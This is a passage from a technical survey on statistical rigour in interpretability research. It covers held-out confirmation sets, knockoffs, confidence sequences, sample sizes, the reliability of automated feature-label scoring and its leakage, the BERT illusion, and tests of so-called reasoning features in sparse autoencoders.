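where β_j is the classifier's weight on the latent and β̃_j its weight on the knockoff. A useless latent is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents scoring below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones score above t. For a target rate q, the method picks the smallest threshold t at which

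(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. This means at most 11 latents scored below −0.158. If the assumptions hold, no more than about 13 of the 129 should be false positives on average.

The guarantee requires the true joint distribution of the latents, but Enkhbayar substituted a multivariate normal distribution, which fits real latents poorly. The third-ranked latent, for example, was active on only 5% of the snippets. The method also needs a reliable estimate of how the latents correlate. The 4,096 snippets were too few to estimate this for all 32,768 latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active. This filter didn't use the labels, so it shouldn't create false findings, but it left 98% of the latents untested.

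Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the 512 latents are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow, because failing to pass is weak evidence that a latent is useless. Knockoffs also define a latent as useless if it adds no information beyond what the other latents provide, so two latents with the same information could both count as useless. Enkhbayar reports the classifier's accuracy, 77.4%, only on the snippets used to train it. The paper calls checking features on other datasets "expensive and often infeasible", but this sentiment dataset has more than 60,000 labelled snippets. Testing the 129 latents on a few thousand new ones would have taken little compute and would not have relied on the normal distribution.

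### Looking more than once

A researcher can also spoil a confirmation set by checking it too often. Suppose they run a test at the 5% significance level after every 100 prompts and stop as soon as the latent passes. With up to ten tests, a useless latent passes about 19% of the time.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies confidence sequences, a method from statistics, to patching experiments. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size, fixed in advance. A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after every prompt, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the researcher can check the results at any time and stop when the answer is clear. The simplest version divides the permitted error probability δ among all possible checks, allowing 6δ/(π²n²) at the nth prompt, which adds up to δ. Its intervals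 are wide, at plus or minus 0.07 after 2,000 prompts. When scores vary little, a more sophisticated version narrows this to about plus or minus 0.005.

Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for the IOI task. Each circuit's score was the share of the lost logit difference recovered by patching its clean activations into a corrupted run. With the narrower intervals, 102 prompts were enough to establish that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% on average, and 357 were enough for 95%. With the simple intervals, the first claim took 1,875 prompts, and 2,000 weren't enough for the second.

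The choice of pass mark still matters, because the 3-head circuit also passed at 95%, after 840 prompts. Passing at that level is therefore no evidence that the other ten heads belong in the circuit. The guarantee covers only a single claim chosen in advance. For a scan over many components, Asiaee suggests dividing the permitted error by the number of components, as in the Bonferroni correction.

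### How many prompts it takes

The size of a confirmation set follows from the smallest effect that the researcher wants to detect. To compare two classes of prompts with a two-sided test, the number needed in each class is roughly

n = 2(z_α + z_β)² / d².

Here d is the true difference, measured in standard deviations. The significance threshold determines z_α, which is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The power, or chance of detecting a real effect, determines z_β, which is 0.84 for 80% power. For a difference of 0.5, the formula gives 2 × 2.80² / 0.25, or 63 prompts per class. With the Bonferroni correction for 16,384 latents, z_α rises to 4.67 and the required number of prompts per class rises to 243. The table gives the number needed per class for other cases.

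| True difference | One planned test | Ten planned tests | All 16,384 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 666 | 1,518 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 107 | 243 |
| 1.0 | 16 | 27 | 61 |

These figures understate how many prompts splitting requires, because the 243 prompts are used for both the search and the test, while the 63 are needed in addition to a discovery set. Suppose a researcher has 243 prompts per class and uses 180 for discovery and 63 for confirmation. A single latent with a true difference of 0.5 would rank first in discovery about 72% of the time and, when it did, would pass the confirmation test 80% of the time, or 58% overall. Running the corrected test on all 243 prompts would detect it 80% of the time.

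Where a valid correction exists, it can be the more powerful choice. Its main disadvantage here is that the latents that pass would show a slightly exaggerated average difference, 0.53 instead of 0.5. But a correction needs a known number of candidates and a formula for the error of each score. A researcher has neither for a label written after reading examples or a circuit adjusted over several rounds, but can still test both on a confirmation set.

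The formula also assumes that prompts are independent, but prompts from the same template are not. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts from 15 templates, and a fifth of the variance in the scores comes from differences between templates. For a claim about templates in general, these prompts give only about as much information as 71 independent ones. Using 10,000 prompts from the same templates would raise that number only to about 75, so adding templates would help far more than adding names.

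For some behaviours, new prompts are easy to produce. The words and templates in the MIB benchmark could produce more than 90 billion different IOI sentences, and a program can generate as many new addition problems as the researcher wants. The researcher can therefore generate a fresh set after the freeze instead of setting prompts aside at the start. The hard part in these cases is writing new templates.

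Other behaviours are rare or hard to produce. A researcher may have only a few dozen transcripts in which a model deceived a user, or may need a doctor to write each medical question. With 20 prompts per class in the confirmation set, the test has 80% power only for differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The researcher might do better to search all the data with a correction, publish the result as provisional and test it when new cases turn up. Language models can write more examples, but the claim then covers only prompts of the kind a model writes, unless someone checks that they resemble the real ones.

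### What interpretability researchers do now

Benchmarks have the most formal arrangements for holding out prompts. MIB has public training, validation and test sets, and a private test set for ranking submissions. Its public IOI prompts share some templates and words with Wang and colleagues' dataset, so they aren't entirely held out for a circuit found on that dataset. For the private set, the organisers used ChatGPT to generate more names, objects and places, and checked them by hand. Every ranked submission reveals a little about the private prompts, so a popular leaderboard will eventually face the problem that the reusable holdout is meant to solve.

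Split sizes vary widely between tasks. The IOI task has 10,000 prompts each for training and validation and 1,000 in each test set. A multiple-choice task about the colours of objects has 110 prompts for training and 50 in each other split. With 50 prompts, a test has 80% power only if the average effect is at least 0.4 standard deviations.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) rates a correlation on the training data as weak evidence that a feature predicts something, and performance on held-out data against a relevant baseline as moderate evidence. For strong evidence, it requires further tests of generalisation and checks for leakage.

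Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* makes the most demanding proposal, with three stages: Predict, Intervene, and Validate. Researchers first derive a prediction from the supposed mechanism, register it before generating any test data, and test it blind. They then intervene on the mechanism, with controls. Finally, without changing any settings, they check whether the claim holds under different conditions.

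Bugaud tested 15 candidate hypotheses on small recurrent networks and rejected 13 because they missed thresholds set in advance. One surviving prediction was correct for 97.8% of the cases it flagged among 300 new networks. The held-out units were whole networks because the claim was about networks of that type. For a claim about how one language model handles prompts, they would be prompts.

It is hard to tell how common held-out testing is. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers, including several of the best known. None contained what they considered a falsifiability test, though three had a partial substitute. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reruns the code of interpretability projects and applied it to 30 projects, 20 of them produced by AI agents. The most common consistency failure was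 a lack of statistical significance. In one project, the report described a test of a circuit, but the code had used only the first 20 examples. The score was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full dataset.

Bai and colleagues also had the agent check whether findings extend to new data, new models or related tasks. Only 10% of projects failed any of these checks, but the human experts rejected some of the checks on new models as too shallow. Neither audit counted how many papers had tested their findings on held-out prompts.

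### Confirmation and exploration

There is a serious case against requiring confirmation. Interpretability researchers often don't know what they are looking for. They notice that a latent behaves oddly, read some examples, form an idea of what it represents and then change their minds. Requiring a fixed claim favours ideas that are easy to state in advance, which may be the least interesting. It also means that a near miss counts as a failure. Someone who commits to the label "repeated names" before the test, when the latent actually represents repeated people, has learned something important, but the result will show only that the label failed.

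Holding back prompts for confirmation also leaves fewer for the search. In the example above, this lowered the chance of finding a real latent from 80% to 58%. In a young field, missing a real mechanism may be worse than pursuing a false one, especially since anyone with access to the model can check a published claim on new prompts, often within a day. Researchers can also end up following formal rules by rote. Lan and colleagues support standards but warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They also discuss the objections that standards stifle creativity, that the field is too young for them, and that its techniques change too quickly.

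They respond by keeping the guidelines minimal and open to revision, and they expect general approaches such as activation patching to last even as particular tools are replaced. But most objections to confirmation are weak if researchers can publish exploratory findings labeled as exploratory. Vaccaro's template has researchers mark each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory in advance. A researcher whose idea of what an odd latent does keeps changing can report all of the work, including the failed attempts, without a confirmation set. The researcher needs one only to claim that the finding holds on untried prompts.

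The ease of running experiments is also a reason to be stricter. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number sways a language model's estimates. The effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive across versions, so a researcher could have published almost any conclusion. Searching another layer or trying another SAE is similarly easy, and readers never see the failed attempts.

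The field can't count on other people to check a finding, because, as Lan and colleagues point out, such work takes time and brings little prestige. The original researcher already has the code and the prompts, and for a template task could run the test in an afternoon. When prompts are rare, labeling the finding exploratory may be the best anyone can do for now. This will only work if reviewers accept papers with that label, because otherwise researchers will be tempted to present their exploratory searches as tests.

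## Whether a feature's label holds on text it was not written from

A label such as "weddings" is a claim about how a latent behaves on all text, but whoever wrote it has usually read a few dozen snippets at most. To test the label, a researcher can run new text through the model and check whether the latent is active where the label implies and inactive elsewhere. Most labelling pipelines include some version of this test, but the result depends heavily on which snippets are used to write the label and which to test it.

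### Why the strongest examples mislead

Suppose a researcher labels a latent in the traditional way, from the twenty snippets that activate it most strongly. The latent is active on 2,000 snippets out of a million. Of these, 400 are about weddings and have activations between 6 and 10. The other 1,600 are about graduations, inaugurations and other ceremonies, and have activations below 6. The top twenty snippets are all about weddings, so the researcher labels the latent "weddings", but this label describes only a fifth of the snippets that activate it.

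Collecting more text doesn't reduce this error, unlike the sampling error in the earlier sections. The top twenty snippets out of ten million are even more extreme than the top twenty out of one million.

A text collection may also lack the text that activates a feature most strongly. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text that strongly activates a given direction in another model. On 30% of the SAE features they tested, the trained model's text produced a higher activation than anything in their collection. However, labels that an explainer model wrote from this text described the features worse than labels written from ordinary text.

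### One BERT neuron, several concepts

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) is the classic demonstration that a label can depend on the text collection it was written from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an early transformer from Google. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 values that BERT's final layer produces for a special token at the start, which researchers often use as a summary of the whole sentence. They then found the sentences in each collection that gave a neuron its highest values.

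On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to represent questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters pulling out things like a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each pattern was clear enough that a researcher with only one of these collections would have had little reason to doubt it.

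Human raters also judged whether sets of ten sentences shared a pattern. Two people rated each set without knowing whether it contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the same space, or sentences drawn at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both raters saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
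| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top ten is poor evidence that a neuron has a special role in the model. The patterns also changed with the collection, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

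Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, the collections occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the top sentences for a given direction come from a different region for each collection. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One rater reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

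They also distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept:

- With a *global* direction, the concept becomes more common as one moves along the direction, whatever kind of text one starts from.
- With a *dataset-level* direction, this is true only within the region that one collection occupies.
- A *local* concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction along which the concept becomes more common.

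To look for directions, they split the sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Five random frequencies would do this 1.7% of the time. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed one in all four collections. Chance would produce far fewer across four independent collections, so global directions do seem to exist. But only about one in fourteen of the trends found in one collection appeared in all of them.

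Neuron 221's label about songs would probably have passed on a confirmation set of new Quora questions, so that set would not have exposed the problem. Testing a label with no stated limits requires several kinds of text.

### How automated scoring works

SAEs have too many latents for people to check by hand, so researchers use language models to both write and test the labels. In the kind of pipeline described earlier, an *explainer* model writes the label from snippets that activate the latent. A second model, the *scorer*, uses the label to predict the latent's activations on other snippets, and the pipeline compares these predictions with the recorded values.

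The prediction can take several forms. In *simulation*, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, the scorer predicts the latent's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Paulo and colleagues introduced two other methods, *detection* and *fuzzing*. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and picks out the ones it expects to activate the latent. In fuzzing, the pipeline marks some of the tokens in a passage and the scorer judges whether they fit the label.

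Researchers often summarise detection and fuzzing results with *balanced accuracy*, the average of two rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected).

Suppose the ceremony latent is labeled "weddings" and tested on 20 active passages drawn at random and 20 inactive ones. About 4 of the active passages will be about weddings. If the scorer accepts those 4, misses the other 16, and wrongly accepts one inactive passage, the score is ½ × (4/20 + 19/20) = 0.575, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

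There are no known correct labels to compare against, and the scorer may miss the same things as the explainer. *DECODE* tries to address this by having people review labels on which several explainers and scores disagree. A good score is evidence that one language model can use another's description to predict the latent's activations, but not that the latent influences the output of the model being studied.

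### Missed cases and false alarms

Now suppose the 20 active passages come from the top of the list, just below the ones the explainer read. All 20 are about weddings, so the scorer accepts every one, and the score rises to ½ × (20/20 + 19/20) = 0.975, even though the label and the latent haven't changed. The test is literally held out, since none of its passages were used to write the label. But its active passages were selected in the same way that produced the mistake, so it can't reveal the 1,600 snippets that the label misses.

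False alarms are harder to find. Suppose another latent is active only on newspaper wedding announcements, and its label is again "weddings". This label is too broad, but a test with only activating passages can't show that. Adding random inactive passages helps little. If one passage in a thousand mentions a wedding, 50 random inactive passages have only about a 5% chance of including one that does. The test needs inactive passages that resemble the active ones, such as scenes from novels in which people get married.

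A scorer that makes no false alarms on 50 random inactive passages could still have a true false-alarm rate of almost 6%. Across a million snippets, that rate would produce about 58,000 false alarms for a latent that is active on only 2,000. This is easy to miss in balanced accuracy, which gives active and inactive passages equal weight even though most latents are inactive on nearly all text. A researcher who wants to use a label to predict when a latent will be active should report the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and how often the latent is active.

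### Scores change with the text and the draw

Even a well-designed test has sampling error. If a scorer's true accuracy is 70% on both kinds of passage, a test with ten of each has a standard error of about 0.10 in balanced accuracy. Cutting this to 0.02 would take about 260 passages of each kind.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how stable label scores are in practice. They studied SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time: the random draw of activating examples, the text collection, the explainer model, or the wording of the label. The collections were two general ones (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia, and computer code from GitHub.

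Their main measure is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within).

Here σ²_between is the variance between features, and σ²_within is the variance in one feature's score when the pipeline changes. A value of 1 means each feature's score stays the same, and a value near 0 means a feature's score under one condition barely predicts its score under another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues call anything under 0.5 poor. Each cell gives the Pythia figure first, then the Apertus figure.

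| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Individual features' detection scores on Pythia rose and fell across the four collections, but the mean stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, so averaging over many features hides the instability. Van der Ben and colleagues also listed the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores, then made the same list from a second draw from the same collection. The two lists overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

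If a researcher picks the features with the highest detection scores, those scores will therefore tend to fall on a new draw, an effect known as the winner's curse. Suppose the average detection score is 0.67 and one feature scores 0.87. With an ICC of 0.18, that feature's expected score on a new draw is about 0.67 + 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.71.

Some of this variation is expected, since a latent for programming terms should score differently on Wikipedia than on code. But differences in subject matter can't easily explain the differences between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. The ICC also depends on which features are in the sample, and will be low if they all have similar scores. The experiment on draws produced new labels as well as new scores, so its figures combine changes in the labels with noise in the tests. The old and new labels were similar in meaning by automatic measures,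 which suggests that much of the instability comes from the tests, but these measures can miss small differences in wording that matter.

On Pythia, which examples were drawn accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. If two papers report different label scores for two kinds of SAE, the difference may come from the text they used.

### When the test items reveal the answer

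Test passages can also contain clues that have nothing to do with the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found such clues in the data on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their labels and scores. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small.

The pipeline cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which puts the peak on the ninth token in 91% of cases. It then marks the tokens where the latent is strongly active, so the ninth token is nearly always marked. In inactive passages, it rarely marks the ninth token. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the label or the text, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Language models given the labels averaged 0.838.

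Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code. Their positions in inactive passages depend on a guess about which version of the code was used. If the positions were random, the rule would score 0.880 and no longer clearly beat the language models. The number of marks is a more certain clue. Inactive passages average 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9, and a rule that only counts marks scored 0.969.

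It is less clear whether the scorers used these clues. In a set of 50 features, each scorer had only 16 passages on which the ninth token suggested the wrong answer, and it usually answered them correctly. But scorers did better on features for which counting marks also worked well, which could mean that they used the count or that those features are easier. A model trained on such data can learn to make predictions without labels. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without labels scored 0.438.

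Simulation data can have a similar flaw. OpenAI's dataset mixes passages that strongly activate a neuron with random ones, and lists the five strongest first. On 400 neurons, predicting activity everywhere in the first five passages and nowhere else gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4's input did not include the order, but a simulator can still score fairly well by distinguishing the two kinds of passage, without identifying which tokens activate the neuron.

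Chen found that the current version of the released code for Paulo and colleagues' pipeline uses the same random seed to draw examples for the explainer and the scorer. As a result, the explainer has already read 10 of each feature's 50 test passages. If a scorer recognises all 10 of these and 70% of the other 40, the overlap raises its hit rate from 70% to 76%. Checking the two lists for duplicates before scoring would catch this.

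The labels still carried some information when Chen tested them on cleaner data, made by cutting 64-token windows from ordinary text so that the peak could fall anywhere. On 49 features, a commercial scoring model called Jev achieved a correlation of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. It had averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages, but the features ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The sets also differ in passage length and in their share of inactive passages, so removing the clues may not explain the whole drop.

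Jev's scores were also much more consistent than those in van der Ben and colleagues' study. Chen compared one half of the test windows with the other and estimated that the ranking of features had a reliability of about 0.9. Part of the difference may be because Chen kept the labels the same and varied only the test text. However, when Chen compared alternative labels for the same feature, the best label differed between the two halves for 25% to 31% of features. So ten windows per feature may be enough to find the well-labelled features, but too few to choose between two labels for the same feature.

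Chen recommends reporting the scorer's score alongside the best score a rule can achieve without the label. Shuffling the labels is another easy check. If the score hardly drops, the scorer is succeeding for some reason other than the labels.

### Separate articles for writing and testing

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) split Wikipedia text by article so that related snippets would not end up in both the labeling and test sets. They used one group of articles to write the labels and another to test them, with about 500,000 tokens in each. None of the articles were in the SAE's training sample. They used a third group to rank the features by importance.

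For each feature, the explainer received up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. The scorer received up to 50 active passages from across that range and 50 random inactive ones. Delisle and Tan also ran a harder version in which the inactive passages activated a similar feature. Two language models alternated as explainer and scorer, so neither scored its own labels.

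They report the *AUROC*, the probability that the scorer rates a random active passage above a random inactive one, which is 0.5 by chance. For 100 randomly chosen features in each of eight models, the average was 0.77 against random inactive passages and 0.68 against the harder inactive passages. The average fell for every model, regardless of which language model wrote the labels. About a third of the labels' apparent advantage over chance therefore came from easy comparisons. A label may be good enough to separate a feature from unrelated text but too vague to separate it from its neighbours.

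The labels were worst for some of the most important features. In five of the eight models, labels for the 100 features whose removal did the most damage had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.57, close to chance, when Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral tested them. With the roles reversed, the scores were between 0.59 and 0.67. Testing only random features would have missed this problem. Delisle and Tan attribute the low scores to a few extremely large activations that an SAE can rebuild from many different sets of features. When they removed the dominant direction before training the SAE, the scores in those models rose to between 0.70 and 0.76.

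Splitting by article doesn't protect against the BERT illusion, because all of the articles came from Wikipedia. Delisle and Tan also didn't score the labels on the articles used to write them, so we can't tell from their results how much using separate articles lowered the scores.

### Committing to a label before reading the text

A stricter approach is to work out a label without seeing any text that activates the feature. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) did this in nine "blind case studies", using features picked at random from a transcoder for the ninth layer of GPT-2 small. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it imitates what an MLP layer does to its input instead of reconstructing activations.

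The researchers could look up which prompts activated a feature and which earlier features contributed, but they saw only the prompts' index numbers, not the text. They could also use the model's weights to work out which words in the vocabulary would activate the earlier features. For one feature, these clues suggested an opening bracket, then a surname, a year and a semicolon, so they guessed that the feature activates on semicolons in academic citations. When they then read the text, the examples that activated the feature most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

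The researchers judged five of their nine guesses to be successes, two mostly successes and two failures. One of the successes was the guess that a feature is largely uninterpretable but sometimes activates on Cyrillic text. With only nine features, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 86%. The method is also too slow for thousands of features. But it does rule out one kind of bias, because the researchers hadn't read the examples and so couldn't have picked only the connections that fit them.

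Automated tests should look for mistakes like these. One guess, that a feature responds to biology as a subject of study, was too narrow because the feature also responds to chemistry, psychology and economics. Another, that a feature responds to past-tense synonyms of "to catch", was too broad because the feature responds only to forms of "caught". Its activation was about 20 on "He was caught" but less than 1 on "He caught the ball". The third guess was that a feature activates on phrases like "with a total estimated". Many of the strongest examples fit this description, and the researchers noticed the mistake only when they looked at weaker ones.

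## Whether features chosen by comparing two prompt sets hold on new prompts

In *contrast selection*, a researcher starts with a concept, such as reasoning or deception, rather than with a latent that needs a label. They collect one set of prompts that involve the concept and another set that don't, then look for the features whose activations differ most between the two. These features usually still separate new prompts of the same two kinds. They often fail to separate prompts that differ only in the concept, because the original sets also differed in wording, length or format.

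### Latents, steering directions and probes

For SAE latents, researchers reduce each latent's activations on a text to one number, usually the activation on the last token or the highest in the text. They average these numbers over each set and rank the latents by the difference. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) uses the absolute difference. Others use *Cohen's d*, the difference divided by the latent's typical standard deviation within the sets, so that latents with large activations have no advantage. Researchers then describe the top-ranked latents as, for example, "reasoning features".

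A *steering direction* is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, calculated it from N multiple-choice questions as

v = (1/N) Σ [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)].

Here x is a question, y₊ is the answer that shows the behaviour, and y₋ is the answer that doesn't. The vector a is the residual stream at one layer and at the answer's position. If adding v makes the model show more of the behaviour, researchers claim to have found a direction for that behaviour.

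A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to tell from the activations which of the two sets a prompt belongs to. It multiplies each number in the residual stream by a weight and adds up the results. If it classifies well, researchers claim that the model represents the concept and that the probe can detect it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) points out that a probe's weights can give a different direction from the difference between the two sets' average activations. The weights give the direction from which the concept is easiest to read, while the difference between averages gives the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

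### Luck and confounds

The same paper models an activation vector as a sum,

a = c·v_c + u·v_u + ε,

where c is how strongly a text involves the concept, u is how strongly it has some unwanted property, v_c and v_u are the directions for the two, and ε is everything else. Subtracting the average over one set from the average over the other gives

difference = Δc·v_c + Δu·v_u + sampling error,

where Δc and Δu are the differences in the averages of c and u. The researcher wants only the first term.

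Sampling error tends to inflate the top score in any large search. The term Δu·v_u is a *confound*. Unlike sampling error, it stays the same size however many prompts the researcher collects, and a random split puts it in both halves of the data.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 texts with step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 plain answers, and uses half of each for discovery. "Wait" or "But" starts a sentence in 60% of the reasoning texts and in 5% of the plain answers. Three of the SAE's 16,384 latents look promising:

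- A lucky latent is active on 30% of all texts, whichever set they come from, but happened to be active on more of the reasoning texts in the discovery half.
- A word latent is active whenever "Wait" or "But" starts a sentence.
- A reasoning latent is active on 70% of reasoning texts and 10% of plain answers, whatever words they contain.

The table shows the expected gap, in percentage points, between the shares of reasoning texts and plain answers that activate each latent. For the last column, the researcher edits the held-out texts so that half the texts in each set contain one of the two words.

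| Latent | Discovery half | Held-out half | Held-out half with the words balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Word | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The random split exposes a latent that separated the two prompt sets by chance, but not one that responds to the word "Wait". Balancing that word across the sets requires inserting it into plain answers and rewriting reasoning texts without it. Either edit alone can miss a problem. A latent that responds to "Wait" only when the writer is really reconsidering something would pass the insertion test, although it misses all reasoning without that word. A latent that responds to reasoning and also to any stray "Wait" would pass the rewriting test.

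Researchers can try to remove confounds at the start by matching the two prompt sets, but they can only match the properties they think of. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that a difference between averages can pick up topic, writing style or length, and that some imbalance can remain even in a dataset designed to avoid it.

### Testing "reasoning features"

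Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran tests of this kind on a large scale. Their reasoning texts came from s1K, which contains detailed solutions to 1,000 hard mathematics problems, and General Inquiry, which contains answers to questions from many fields with the thinking written out. For non-reasoning texts, they used ordinary text from the Pile. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and kept the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's d.

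They repeated this in 22 configurations. The 14 main ones pair each of the two collections with each of seven layers: three from each of two Gemma 3 models and one from a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The other eight cover three more models and two other ways of ranking the latents.

The average d of the selected latents was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main configurations. With 1,000 texts per set, the best of 16,384 latents that don't distinguish the sets would reach only about 0.18 by chance, so chance explains very little of the measured separation. Nearly all of the candidates would have held up on a random split. However, mathematical solutions differ from web text in subject, vocabulary and tone as well as in reasoning.

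#### Inserting a few tokens

For each candidate latent, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They then inserted a few of these into non-reasoning text, typically three tokens in a 64-token passage. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting the tokens at the front or scattering them, and classified each latent by the method that had the largest effect.

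Adding up the 1,400 candidates in the main configurations gives these totals:

| Effect of the inserted tokens | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 614 | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 167 | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible or not significant | 364 | 26% |

Across these configurations, 45% to 90% of candidates showed at least a small effect. Effects were weaker in other models. In the two Gemma 2 models, at most 8% of candidates showed a large effect, and around half showed none.

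Selecting the best of eight attempts matters little here because, with 500 texts in each group, a useless insertion would show even a small effect less than 1% of the time. A bigger problem is that Ma and colleagues compared the edited text only with unedited text. Inserting three unrelated words would have shown how much of the effect comes from disrupting the passage.

A small effect also doesn't mean that the tokens fully explain a latent. In one layer of the larger Gemma 3 model, inserting the tokens raised the candidates' average activation from 417 to 550, close to their average of 558 on reasoning text. But a few very active latents dominate those averages. The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so the tokens seem to account for about a third of the difference for a typical candidate.

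#### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test the remaining candidates, up to 20 per configuration. For each latent, Gemini read examples, proposed what the latent responds to, and wrote two kinds of text meant to disprove the "reasoning" interpretation. A non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it brought the latent to at least half of its highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase of a reasoning text counted if the latent stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round for up to ten rounds, stopping once it had three counterexamples of each kind, and then gave a verdict.

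None of the 248 latents tested in the main configurations or the 126 tested in the others counted as a genuine reasoning feature. One latent activated strongly on advice to tourists about what they "first need to" do to reach a ruined temple. Another responded to words like "separately" and "individually", including in a text about packing china. When Gemini rewrote the original reasoning without the typical phrases, these latents stopped activating.

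This standard was severe, because a latent that handles 90% of even these adversarial texts correctly would usually fail. If each attempt at a counterexample has a 10% chance of success, 50 attempts will produce at least three counterexamples 89% of the time. Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. In one "non-reasoning" text, somebody works out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf, which many people would call reasoning. Some of the paraphrases replaced a train of thought with a summary of its result.

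The tests are good evidence that these latents depend on phrasing, so calling them reasoning features is unjustified. But the tests don't show that the latents carry no information about reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a latent might respond to both phrasing and reasoning, or that the model might spread reasoning over many latents.

The candidates also depended heavily on the choice of reasoning texts. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 latents for one collection of texts were also in the top 100 for the other, a Jaccard overlap of 0.06 to 0.19. That is still well above chance, which would produce less than one shared latent.

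#### Why sparse latents favour simple cues

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose reasoning text always moves the activations by an amount a in one direction, because of a recurring word, and by a total of about b spread randomly over k − 1 other directions, because people can phrase the same reasoning in many ways. SAE training applies a penalty λ to activity in the latents. In their simplified model, the optimal SAE shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero.

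With a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and 100 other directions, the word's component shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared size. The other components are typically around 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, and together keep only about 1%. The SAE therefore represents the word but almost none of the rest, even though the rest was equally large in total. Training real SAEs is more complicated, so this is a possible explanation and doesn't prove that they can't represent reasoning.

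### What the text alone gives away

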